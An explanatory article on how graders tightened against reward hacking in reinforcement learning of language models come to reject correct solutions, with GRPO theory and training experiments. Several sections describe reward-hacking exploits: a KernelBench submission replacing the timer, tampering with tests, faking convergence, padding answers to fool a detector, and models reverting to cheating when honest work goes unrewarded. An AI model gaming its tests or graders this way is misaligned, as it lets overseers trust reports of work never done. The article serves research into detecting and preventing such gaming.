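# Correct solutions rejected by graders tightened against reward hacking

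## How a grader patch comes to reject correct work

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. When the task is to solve a mathematics problem or fix code, the reward usually comes from an automatic *grader*, a program or second language model that scores the output, most often 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Many papers call the grader a verifier. The model being trained is the *policy*, and one attempt by the policy at a problem is a *rollout*.

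A grader measures something that usually goes along with doing the task, such as a final answer that matches a stored one or a set of tests that pass, rather than directly measuring whether the policy did the task. An *exploit* is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task, and using one is commonly called "reward hacking". Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. Its grader timed each submission with an ordinary Python function. A submission could replace that function with one that always returned zero, and the grader would then report an infinite speedup.

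A *grader patch* is a change to the grader or its environment that blocks an exploit, such as moving the timer into a process that the submission cannot alter. *Hardening* means repeatedly searching for exploits and applying grader patches. For example, *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, added a check after each successful attack and tested it on both the attack and the *reference solutions*, the known-correct solutions that ship with the tasks. But a rule written to block one cheat can also reject correct solutions that resemble the cheat or merely differ from what the engineer expected.

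### The two grading errors

| | Grader accepts (reward 1) | Grader rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | true positive (TP) | **false negative (FN)** |
| Output is incorrect | **false positive (FP)** | true negative (TN) |

An exploit that works is a false positive. A correct solution that earns nothing is a false negative. Each error has a rate, and the two rates have different denominators:

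- false-negative rate = P(reward = 0 | output correct) = FN / (FN + TP)
- false-positive rate = P(reward = 1 | output incorrect) = FP / (FP + TN)

(One minus both rates is Youden's J, a quantity that matters for the theory of learning from faulty rewards.)

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected about 226,000 answers that a common mathematics grader had rejected, and found that 38.5 percent of them were correct. This share of rejected answers is easy to confuse with the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that a grader rejects. For example, a grader that rejects 60 of 600 correct outputs and all 100 incorrect ones has a false-negative rate of 10 percent, even though 60 of its 160 rejections, or 37.5 percent, are mistakes.

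*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, distinguishes random errors from *systematic errors*, which are tied to some feature of the output, such as its notation or a particular word. Training can teach the policy to provoke or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones, because only systematic errors follow a pattern. False negatives caused by a grader patch tend to be systematic, since a patch is a rule about some property of the output.

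### What one wrongly rejected rollout does

Many current training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy produces several rollouts on the same problem, and these form a *group*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Xu and colleagues used eight. The grader gives each rollout *i* a reward r_i, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

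A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. What counts is therefore how a rollout fares against its neighbours.

Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group are correct. If the grader scores all eight accurately, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If it gives one of the correct rollouts a 0, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484.

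| Rollouts in the group | Advantage, faultless grading | Advantage, one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, accepted | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| One correct, wrongly rejected | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Four incorrect | −1.00 | −0.77 |

The update now pushes the policy away from the rejected correct rollout exactly as hard as from the wrong ones. It pushes less hard away from the wrong ones than before, and harder towards the three correct rollouts that the grader still accepts. If those three share a format that the rejected one lacks, training reinforces that format along with the mathematics.

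On a hard problem, a wrong rejection can instead remove the whole training signal. Suppose only one of the eight rollouts is correct. Under faultless grading, its advantage is +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. But if the grader rejects the one correct rollout, all eight rewards are zero, the standard deviation is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero instead of undefined.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group". *DAPO* (2025), a widely cited variant of the method, discards such groups and samples other problems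 to fill the batch, so a problem whose only correct rollout was wrongly rejected drops out of that step.

### Four kinds of tightening

The simplest patch is a stricter output format. Suppose a grader searches the whole response for the stored answer, 12, and the policy learns to write out every number from 1 to 100. The engineer changes the grader to read only a boxed answer on the last line. A rollout that derives the result correctly and ends "so the floor needs 12 tiles" now receives no reward. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four mathematics graders, Xin (2026) describes such a grader as extracting a piece of text, normalising it, and then comparing it with the reference. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. In the audit, a full stop after a correct expression sometimes caused a rejection.

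Coding tasks more often receive an added test. Suppose a task asks for a function to sort products by price, and a policy stores the sorted lists from the existing tests. The engineer adds a test with new products, two of which cost the same, and copies the expected order from the reference solution. A correct function that puts those two in the opposite order now fails, even though the task never specified an order for equal prices. Zhong and colleagues report a real case on a task about debugging a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Some submissions had faked the signal that the fitting procedure had converged, so an automated fixer added tests that compared gradients with a reference. The tests blocked the fakes but also rejected attempts that had added regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, which changes the gradient. Zhong and colleagues count these attempts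 as legitimate, though one could argue about whether the task allowed that change.

Engineers can also apply a stricter rule for when two answers count as equivalent. One grader that Xin examined allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000 between an answer and the reference, so it accepted 10,001 where the right answer was 10,000. Comparing the two strings exactly would close that gap, but it would also reject "0.5" where the stored answer is "1/2", along with every other correct answer in an unexpected notation. A narrower patch, such as exact arithmetic on parsed numbers, would avoid these rejections, but it needs a parser that can handle whatever the policy writes.

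The remaining kind of patch restricts what a solution may use, or penalises what looks like cheating. If a policy has been reading expected outputs from a test folder, an engineer may block every file outside the working directory. A correct calendar program that loads the operating system's time-zone data will then crash. Cheating detectors examine the code itself. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one for software tasks, in which a model judge examined submissions that had passed the tests and set the reward to zero for those it classified as successful hacks. Such a judge could mistake a legitimate table of month lengths for memorised answers.

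In KernelBench, the automated fixer disabled some of Python's facilities for inspecting running code. This broke `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch call for submitting custom GPU code, which the task instructions themselves demonstrate. The only check on the patch was a run of the reference solution, which never calls `load_inline`, so it kept passing and the fault went unnoticed. A reference solution follows one path through a task, and Reflection AI found with its terminal tasks that agents take paths the reference scripts do not exercise.

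### Grader regressions

A *grader regression* is a correct output that the grader accepted before a grader patch and rejects after it. Write c(x, y) = 1 if output y is correct for problem x under the instruction the policy received, and let G_old and G_new be the grader before and after the patch. Then y is a grader regression when

c(x, y) = 1, G_old(x, y) = 1 and G_new(x, y) = 0.

Over a fixed set of correct outputs, the change in the false-negative rate equals the share that the patch newly rejects minus the share that it newly accepts. A patch that newly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs and newly accepts another 5 percent leaves the rate unchanged, so finding regressions requires running the same outputs through both versions of the grader. Zhong and colleagues did this on KernelBench, generating the submissions once and scoring them against successive versions.

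Few other studies have measured the change that a patch made. Most published rates describe graders as they stand, including those from the audits by Xin and by Xu and colleagues, whose false negatives include correct work the grader has always rejected. Gupta and Joshi add that almost all of the rates they compiled come from fixed sets of outputs, while the outputs in a training run shift as the policy learns. These rates indicate how often strict graders go wrong, but not how much more correct work a grader rejects after a patch closes an exploit.

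Hardening trials come closer, using two measures. The *attack success rate* is how often a model told to cheat earns the reward by cheating. The *legitimate solve rate*, which papers often call the "benign" rate, is how often the grader accepts attempts by a model told to solve the task normally. On 77 terminal tasks that Zhong and colleagues hardened, the legitimate solve rate fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent.

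### Cases that look like regressions

Reward can fall after a patch because the patch is working. If a problem is too hard for the policy and every earlier success came from the exploit, the patch drops reward on that problem to zero without rejecting any correct work. A grader that rejects everything would produce the same rewards, so Reflection AI had model judges investigate groups with no successes to distinguish problems that were too hard from underspecified requirements, broken environments and grading failures.

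A wrong reference answer causes false negatives whether or not the grader has been patched. If the stored answer is 14 and the right one is 15, both versions of the grader reject 15. Xu and colleagues found three such questions while checking rejected answers. In coding tasks, the reference solution may not match the task's description. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found 15 cases in one training set where the model's submitted fix followed the description more closely than the reference did. A patch can also expose a wrong reference. If a loose numerical tolerance let correct answers pass despite a slightly wrong reference, tightening it can make the grader reject them, a regression that should be repaired in the answer key.

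Unstated requirements need more care. Reflection AI gives the example of a task that doesn't specify the file format of the result, so the grader must handle a range of reasonable formats. Reflection AI considers a requirement fair if someone could determine it from the problem statement and the visible files. If these determine the format, an output in another format was never correct, and an older grader that accepted it was too lax. If they don't, and the grader has always required one format, the fault is in the specification and not in a patch. Outputs newly rejected after a patch are regressions only if the patch added the requirement and the problem statement and visible files don't determine it. Xin similarly reports rejections that depend on boxing, units or surrounding text as ambiguity in the specification, never as grader defects.

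Engineers may also change the task on purpose. If "return any shortest route" becomes "return the shortest route with the fewest turns", the new grader rightly rejects some outputs that used to be correct. But the policy has to receive the new instruction too. If the grader changes before the instruction does, rejecting outputs that correctly follow the old instruction is a regression.

### A correct output by a forbidden route

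The definition leaves open what "correct" covers. Suppose a policy has to repair a bug, finds the official repair in the later history of the repository, and copies it. The fix is correct, but a patch then sets the reward to zero for any rollout that read the history. This is a grader regression if the designer meant to reward working code, but if the designer meant to reward working out the repair, the earlier acceptance was a false positive and the patch corrects it. Gupta and Joshi similarly observe that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a grading error only if the intended reward covers the steps. Engineers can't tell from the output which reward was intended, so they have to decide what "correct" covers before they count grading errors. Reflection AI avoided the question in this case by deleting the later history from its task environments.

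Engineers can also mistake a correct fix for an exploit. Rajan asked a model to write fixes that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem, and did not show it the reference solution. Of the 91 supposed exploits that passed, 28 were identical to the reference solution apart from spacing and comments. When a bug is small, the shortest code that passes the tests is often the real repair. A grader patch that blocked one of those 28 would also reject the reference solution, so an engineer who tested the patch against the reference would notice the mistake. The same test can miss a patch that blocks a correct fix different from the reference.

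## Theory: how false negatives remove learning signal

A wrong rejection distorts the advantages in one group, but much of the distortion cancels because training averages over thousands of groups. If the grader errs at random, simple algebra is enough to calculate the distortion that remains.

Let r* be the reward that a faultless grader would give, 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let r be the reward that the actual grader gives. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate. An incorrect output then earns a 1 with probability ρ⁺, and a correct output earns a 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

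E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for error rates that are the same on every problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) lets the rates differ between problems. The factor in front of r* is Youden's J, which is 1 for a grader that makes no errors and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often. A grader that rejects half of all correct outputs and accepts no incorrect ones has a J of 0.5.

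GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the grader accepts a share q = ρ⁺ + Jp of its outputs, and subtracting q leaves, on average:

- for a correct output, (1 − ρ⁻) − q = J(1 − p)
- for an incorrect output, ρ⁺ − q = −Jp

The constant ρ⁺ drops out, and the gap between a correct and an incorrect output shrinks from 1 under perfect grading to J. A grader patch therefore widens the gap only if it lowers the false-positive rate by more than it raises the false-negative rate.

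GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), which makes the gap in advantages J/σ. False negatives change σ as well. With a false-negative rate of 50 percent and no false positives, the gap falls by 30 percent on a problem that the policy solves 5 percent of the time, because rarer acceptances also lower σ. On a problem that it solves 95 percent of the time, σ rises and the gap falls by 78 percent. (These figures assume large groups.)

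Cai and colleagues point out that correcting the reward for known values of both error rates, by subtracting ρ⁺ and dividing by J, has no effect in GRPO. Subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor, so the corrected rewards give the same advantages as before. Cai and colleagues' own corrections bypass this normalisation.

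### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the gap J/σ to predict the course of a whole training run. They take a single problem and follow the total probability p of a correct output. If the steps are small and sampling noise averages out (a "mean-field" model), p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. (Their version follows the probability of an incorrect output, which moves at the same speed in the opposite direction.) One factor p(1 − p) is there because the comparison needs both correct and incorrect outputs. The other reflects that a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's underlying scores change.

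Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is above 0, p rises towards 1. If J is 0, p drifts only because of random sampling. If J is below 0, the grader is more likely to accept an incorrect output than a correct one, and p falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues observed this change of direction in training runs where they flipped rewards at random.

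A grader that never accepts an incorrect output has J = 1 − ρ⁻, which cannot be negative. In this model, rejecting correct outputs can slow learning, or stop it if the grader rejects all of them, but it cannot cause collapse without false positives.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Solving their equation for a grader with only false negatives shows that the slowdown depends on the target pass rate. A policy that starts at a 20 percent pass rate needs about 2.1 times as many steps to reach 90 percent, but about five times as many to reach 99 percent. After t steps, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the grader has no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if it has any.

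Training finishes slowly because each advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When the policy is nearly always right and the grader makes no errors, a single incorrect output among eight receives an advantage of −2.65. If the grader also rejects about half of the seven correct outputs, the incorrect output receives only about −0.9, and so do the rejected correct ones.

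Early in training, however, false negatives do less damage than false positives at the same J. For a J of 0.3 and a pass rate of 10 percent, the gap in advantages is 1.76 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives. At a 90 percent pass rate, the two figures swap.

### When a delay becomes a loss

The prediction that noise changes only the speed of learning holds only if training is unlimited. Suppose the training budget runs out at the step where faultless grading would have brought the policy from 20 to 90 percent. With a 50 percent false-negative rate, the policy would have reached only about 71 percent by that step, according to Rad and colleagues' equation. The final model would be 19 points worse than one trained with faultless grading, although more training would close the gap.

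More training may not recover it if the run uses a KL penalty, a term that lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Rad and colleagues leave this term out of their main result. When they add it, the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the reference model, and a smaller J means a weaker push. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final pass rate is then strictly lower than under faultless grading, however long training runs, though still above that of the reference model. In their analysis the final pass rate p satisfies

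log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref)) + J / (βσ)

where p_ref is the reference model's pass rate and β is the weight of the penalty.

The size of the loss depends on β. With p_ref at 20 percent and a β of 1, the formula gives a final pass rate of 68 percent under faultless grading and 45 percent with a 50 percent false-negative rate. With a β of 0.1, both rates are above 99 percent. The formula assumes that every iteration finds the exact optimum, which does not happen in real training. Gupta and Joshi use the budget and the penalty to explain why some studies found only a delay under random errors while others found lower final accuracy.

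### Which problems still produce a contrast

The mean-field model averages over groups, which hides how many of them carry no information because their rewards are all equal. For eight independent rollouts, each accepted with probability q, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one 1 and at least one 0, is

P(mixed) = 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

The two subtracted terms are the chances that the grader accepts all eight and that it rejects all eight. The table compares a perfect grader with one that rejects 50 percent of correct outputs at random and accepts no incorrect ones, so q = p/2.

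| True pass rate | Mixed groups, faultless grading | Mixed groups, 50% false negatives | Share of rejected outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 33.7% | 99.2% | 90.5% |

On the hardest problem, nearly half of the useful groups disappear. With eight rollouts per group, the average gap in advantages therefore falls by about 48 percent, rather than the 30 percent given by the large-group formula. Increasing the group size to 16 would bring the share of mixed groups back to 33.3 percent, but it would double the compute used for sampling.

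Problems of medium difficulty lose little learning signal. On the nearly solved problem, the number of mixed groups triples, but almost all of the added contrast is false. With a faultless grader, every mixed group at a 95 percent pass rate contains a real mistake for training to discourage, whereas nine in ten of the outputs the faulty grader rejects are correct, and the update pushes the policy away from them. These pushes nearly cancel over many groups because the grader accepts correct outputs as often as it rejects them, but they add noise that obscures the signal from real mistakes. At this error rate, the share of mixed groups rises for any problem that the policy solves more than two thirds of the time.

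### Errors that follow a format or a problem

All of these results assume that wrong rejections occur independently at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, note that the rates of random errors stay constant during training, while those of systematic errors can change with the policy's behaviour. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real graders can violate the random model, and treat its two error rates as effective averages. It helps to separate false negatives that depend on an output's format from those that depend on the problem.

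Suppose the grader rejects a notation that half of the policy's correct outputs use. If the policy chooses its notation independently in each rollout, the first groups are mixed exactly as often as under random errors. But the accepted notation receives more reward than the rejected one, so training favours it and the false-negative rate falls. The policy can escape the error by giving up a valid notation. In Rad and colleagues' model, the range of answers narrows even under faultless grading, because one kind of correct solution eventually crowds out the others, normally the kind that was most common at the start. A format rule can change which kind remains. If the policy uses the rejected notation in every rollout, however, training has no accepted output to reinforce.

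Now suppose the grader works perfectly on half of the problems and rejects every correct output on the other half. The average false-negative rate is again 50 percent. Since El Mansouri and colleagues' formula holds problem by problem, J is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. At a true pass rate of 50 percent, only 49.6 percent of all groups are mixed, compared with 90.0 percent under random errors. Larger groups don't help, because the grader never accepts an output on the affected problems. If it also accepts an occasional incorrect output on one of them, J is negative there, and the model predicts that the policy will unlearn the correct answer to that problem rather than just learn it more slowly. This can happen even if the average J over the dataset is well above 0.

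Real graders seem to fall between the extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin that measured how strongly rule-based graders' failures cluster within groups of eight rollouts. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where independent errors would give about 0 and all-or-nothing errors would give 1. They caution that part of the clustering may arise because rollouts on the same problem share its difficulty.

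### How filtering loses problems

DAPO replaces problems whose sampled solutions all receive the same reward, which saves computation when the grader is right but changes which problems the policy trains on when the grader is wrong.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of problems with true pass rates of 5, 50 and 95 percent. With faultless grading, the hard problems and the nearly solved ones each make up 20 percent of the groups left after the filter removes those with equal rewards. If the grader randomly rejects half of correct solutions, the hard problems' share falls to 9 percent and the nearly solved problems' share rises to 48 percent, so almost half of each batch goes to problems on which the policy has little left to learn.

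If grading errors are random, a hard problem can still provide learning signal on a later attempt. Suppose a policy attempts a problem ten times, with eight rollouts each time and a pass rate that stays at 5 percent. Under perfect grading, it has a 1.7 percent chance of never producing a mixed group. Random false negatives raise that chance to 13 percent. If the grader rejects every correct answer to the problem, the chance is 100 percent. The rewards are then identical to those of a problem the policy cannot solve, so the filter drops the problem every time. An engineer who removes problems with no recorded success would delete it permanently.

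Choosing problems by pass rate can also fail for easy problems. Rad and colleagues' equation implies that, with accurate grading, the policy learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time, which agrees with earlier work they cite on difficulty filtering. But an engineer observes q, the share of outputs the grader accepts, not p. If the policy always solves a problem but the grader rejects half of its answers, the observed pass rate is 50 percent and the problem looks ideal for training.

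### Why hard problems may suffer most

The calculations so far have applied the same false-negative rate to easy and hard problems, but the rates can differ widely. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which Zhou, Xu and colleagues studied language models that judge a solution without seeing a reference answer. They ranked problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning by the average pass rate of 15 models, and sampled 5,000 correct responses from each quarter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rejected 49.0 percent of the correct responses from the hardest quarter and 0.6 percent from the easiest.

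Zhou and colleagues found that such graders tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems their own solution is often wrong, which makes a correct response look like a mistake. A second model examined GPT-4o's reasoning and found this kind of error in 39.1 percent of the false negatives on hard problems. Acceptance of correct responses also varied more among hard problems than among easy ones, which suggests that the errors depend on the particular problem as well as its difficulty. Two models that reason at length before judging also rejected correct responses more often on harder problems.

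Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of incorrect responses rejected. This equals (1 + J)/2. On hard mathematics problems, the balanced accuracy of the more capable graders levelled off at around 0.65, or a J of about 0.3. On hard verbal-reasoning problems it fell below 0.5, so J was negative. Many of these were multiple-choice questions with only three or four options. A grader that picks the wrong option rejects every correct response and accepts the responses that share its mistake.

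Zhou and colleagues did not measure any of this during training. They studied how to select good answers from a fixed model, so no policy learned from the verdicts. The main cause they identified does not carry over to ordinary answer checkers, because a grader with a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi therefore only hypothesize that the errors of reference-based graders shift as the policy changes. The evidence applies more directly to model judges without a reference, including those that engineers add to detect cheating, if they also have to work out what a legitimate solution would look like.

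If false negatives concentrate on hard problems, the overall false-negative rate will understate the rate on those problems, because they contribute few correct outputs to the average. For example, suppose half the problems have a pass rate of 5 percent and half have a pass rate of 95 percent. If the grader rejects 49.0 percent of correct outputs on the hard problems and 0.6 percent on the easy ones, the rates Zhou and colleagues report, the false-negative rate over all correct outputs is only 3 percent.

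## Training experiments: what a policy learns when correct answers are refused

The theory predicts that random false negatives slow learning, whereas the effect of systematic ones depends on whether the policy can avoid them. To test this, researchers must know which answers are correct, so they usually take a nearly error-free grader and add errors on purpose. Egashira and colleagues did so with sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises together with their answers.

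Egashira and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base from Alibaba and OLMo3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, using DAPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. At the chosen difficulty, both models began with a reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 under error-free grading. They then tested the trained models on 500 further problems, sampling 16 answers to each. The table gives the percentage of these answers that were correct.

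| Grader during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Faultless | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
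| Accepts incorrect answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random errors delay learning but barely change final performance. Qwen's results fit this, since it lost only 1.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo lost 13.5 points and failed all 16 attempts on 13.0 percent of the test problems, compared with 3.8 percent after error-free grading. Longer training might have closed the gap, but OLMo was still behind at the end of the 500-step budget, and Gupta and Joshi record this as a loss in their survey.

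### Rejecting one notation

The LaTeX marker in the table opens a displayed equation. Egashira and colleagues chose it because it was the most common formatting pattern in the runs with error-free grading. Their grader gave a reward of 0 to every answer with the marker, even correct ones. A careless patch to a grader's format rules could have the same effect.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers with the marker, one correct answer without it, and one incorrect answer. The grader accepts only the correct answer without the marker, which receives an advantage of +1.73, while the other three receive −0.58 each. The update therefore makes the marker less likely and correct arithmetic without it more likely. Once the marker has almost disappeared, the false negatives have too, and the policy can learn arithmetic from an accurate signal.

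OLMo stopped using a valid way of writing its solutions but still reached 93.0 percent, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the marker. It did much worse when the grader rejected half its correct answers at random, because it could not learn to avoid random rejections.

When the rule was reversed to reject correct answers that lacked the marker, OLMo reached only 84.6 percent, more than eight points lower than under the opposite rule. One possible reason is that OLMo seldom wrote the marker at first, which would have left few accepted answers to reinforce.

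Format rules can also do more damage. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which a policy was trained with a grader that rejected some correct answers because of their format. The policy scored 20.4 without any correction for these false negatives and 31.2 with one. The correction estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second grader.

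A valid style may also be harder to replace outside arithmetic. In the KernelBench case, where a patch broke the standard call for submitting custom GPU code, a policy could recover its reward by avoiding that call. It would then get no further training on solutions that need the call, even if some of them run faster.

### Changing the form of a correct answer

Egashira and colleagues tested a far more extreme rule, which rejected any answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Both models normally answered in English, so the false-negative rate began close to 1. It still fell quickly, and accuracy then rose after a longer delay than with the LaTeX marker, because the policy had to shift away from English before it received much useful signal about arithmetic.

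Qwen escaped the rule by learning to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its responses with repeated English words, which caused the detector to misclassify them. Both models were still solving the sums, so the grader was accepting correct work, but a user who had asked in English would be poorly served by either answer.

Some changes of form are harmless or even useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned to put the final answer in a LaTeX box so that Math-Verify, a rule-based mathematics grader, could find it. An engineer would probably welcome that change, but the reward would recover in much the same way if the policy had switched to Chinese. Someone therefore has to read the outputs to find out whether the policy has adopted a sensible format or a strange one.

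### When learning stalls

Changing notation or language doesn't help if the grader rejects every answer to a problem. Egashira and colleagues point out that if this happens across a whole domain, performance there can at best level off. For example, a patch might block a software library that every statistics task requires. The policy would then learn nothing from those tasks, though it might still improve at statistics through practice on other problems.

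Egashira and colleagues argue this but did not test it, although Gupta and Joshi list it among the observed effects of false negatives. There is little reason to doubt it, because it follows directly from how group-based training works. It is still unknown how much a policy can make up for the loss by learning from other domains.

In the false-positive runs, one grader accepted any answer within 10 percent of the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, so the models had little to learn from, and both stopped well short of the accuracy they reached under faultless grading. When the grader instead accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

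False negatives and false positives change differently during training because the policy is rewarded for any answer the grader accepts, correct or not. The policy therefore tends to produce fewer of the correct answers that the grader rejects, when it can avoid them, and more of the incorrect answers that the grader accepts, when it can reach them.

### Equal J in code generation

Rad and colleagues used random errors, which remove this difference in direction, to compare false negatives with false positives at the same value of Youden's J. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the true verdicts, which came from unit tests, at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, and averaged the results.

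| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems. With a J of 0.3, the trained policy kept 40 percent of the gain from faultless grading when all the errors were false negatives, but only about 23 percent when all were false positives. The difference is only about eight problems, and Rad and colleagues report no spread for the averages in their table of results, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

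Rad and colleagues link the result to their finding that false negatives make learning finish more slowly, but that finding predicts the opposite order, with false negatives doing more harm. Their formula for the gap in advantages explains the result better, since it predicts that false negatives are the less harmful error when the pass rate is low, as it was throughout these runs.

The same formula predicts that false negatives do more harm when the pass rate is high, and the decimal sums partly test this. J is 0.5 whether the grader rejects half of correct answers or accepts half of incorrect ones. OLMo, which approached a pass rate of 90 percent, did worse with the false negatives (80.0 percent against 87.4), as the formula predicts. Qwen did slightly better with them (84.1 against 82.2), although its pass rate was also high by the end. Together, the experiments don't support a general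 rule that random false negatives do less harm than random false positives.

These errors were all artificial, but Gupta and Joshi also report a comparison by Xu and colleagues that used the natural mistakes of a rule-based mathematics grader. False negatives slowed early learning, and the policy ended with a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a small model rechecked the grader's rejections. If the small model also accepted some incorrect answers, the difference understates or overstates the cost of false negatives. Gupta and Joshi note that the small model's false-positive rate is unreported.

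### Turning to an exploit

A policy that earns little reward from honest work may also turn to cheating if an exploit is still available. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems in an environment where the models could tamper with the tests. At first the models often tried to cheat and mostly failed. They then tried solving the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. Later they went back to cheating and succeeded. This pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. By the end of training, the models could solve only 1 to 2 percent of test problems honestly.

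Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned reward too rarely. To test this, they limited how many of the 256 rollouts per step could count as correct in each update, first to 50, then 40, and so on down to 10. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. They also tried easier problems, on which honest solutions earned reward more often. Phi-4-mini then kept solving honestly, while Llama, which still solved fewer problems, went back to cheating.

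The limit on correct rollouts resembles a high false-negative rate because both leave correct work unrewarded. But a rollout above the limit was left out of the update, whereas a wrongly rejected one usually receives a negative advantage. False negatives might therefore lead to cheating sooner than the limit did, though Wu and Tang did not test them.

An experiment with another model supports this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a similar loophole. When the problems were hard and the model initially solved about 20 percent of them, it ended up cheating in all ten runs. When they were easier and it initially solved about 49 percent, it ended up cheating in six of ten runs, and the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the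 easier runs made little difference, so the easier problems had not just delayed the cheating. A grader that rejected about 60 percent of correct solutions would lower the reward on the easier problems to the level of the hard ones, although easier problems may also reduce cheating in other ways.

Egashira and colleagues tested false negatives and an exploit together. Their grader rejected answers in English and accepted any non-English answer that contained the word "Certainly". Qwen answered in Chinese, which made it unlikely to write the English word, so its learning was only delayed. OLMo's accuracy levelled off at 54.3 percent with the exploit alone but collapsed completely when false negatives were added, so for this model they made the exploit far more harmful.

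A grader patch creates this danger if it rejects correct work while another exploit remains open, which often happens in hardening trials. If the patch closes the only exploit the policy can find, the policy has no exploit to return to, and the false negatives can only slow or block learning.

### Penalties for suspected cheating

Engineers can also penalise rollouts that a cheating detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags an honest and correct solution, the penalty acts as a false negative in the reward.

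*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), tested this approach with Qwen3-4B in two environments. In one, the policy could overwrite the tests for its code. In the other, a medical chat, it earned partial reward for flattering the patient. The paper compared two kinds of intervention. One penalised rollouts that a detector had flagged. The other, inoculation prompting, openly asked for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model would be less likely to adopt it elsewhere. The best interventions performed about as well as training without the exploit and did not significantly increase cheating. But results varied between runs, and the paper lists imperfect detection as an unsolved problem.

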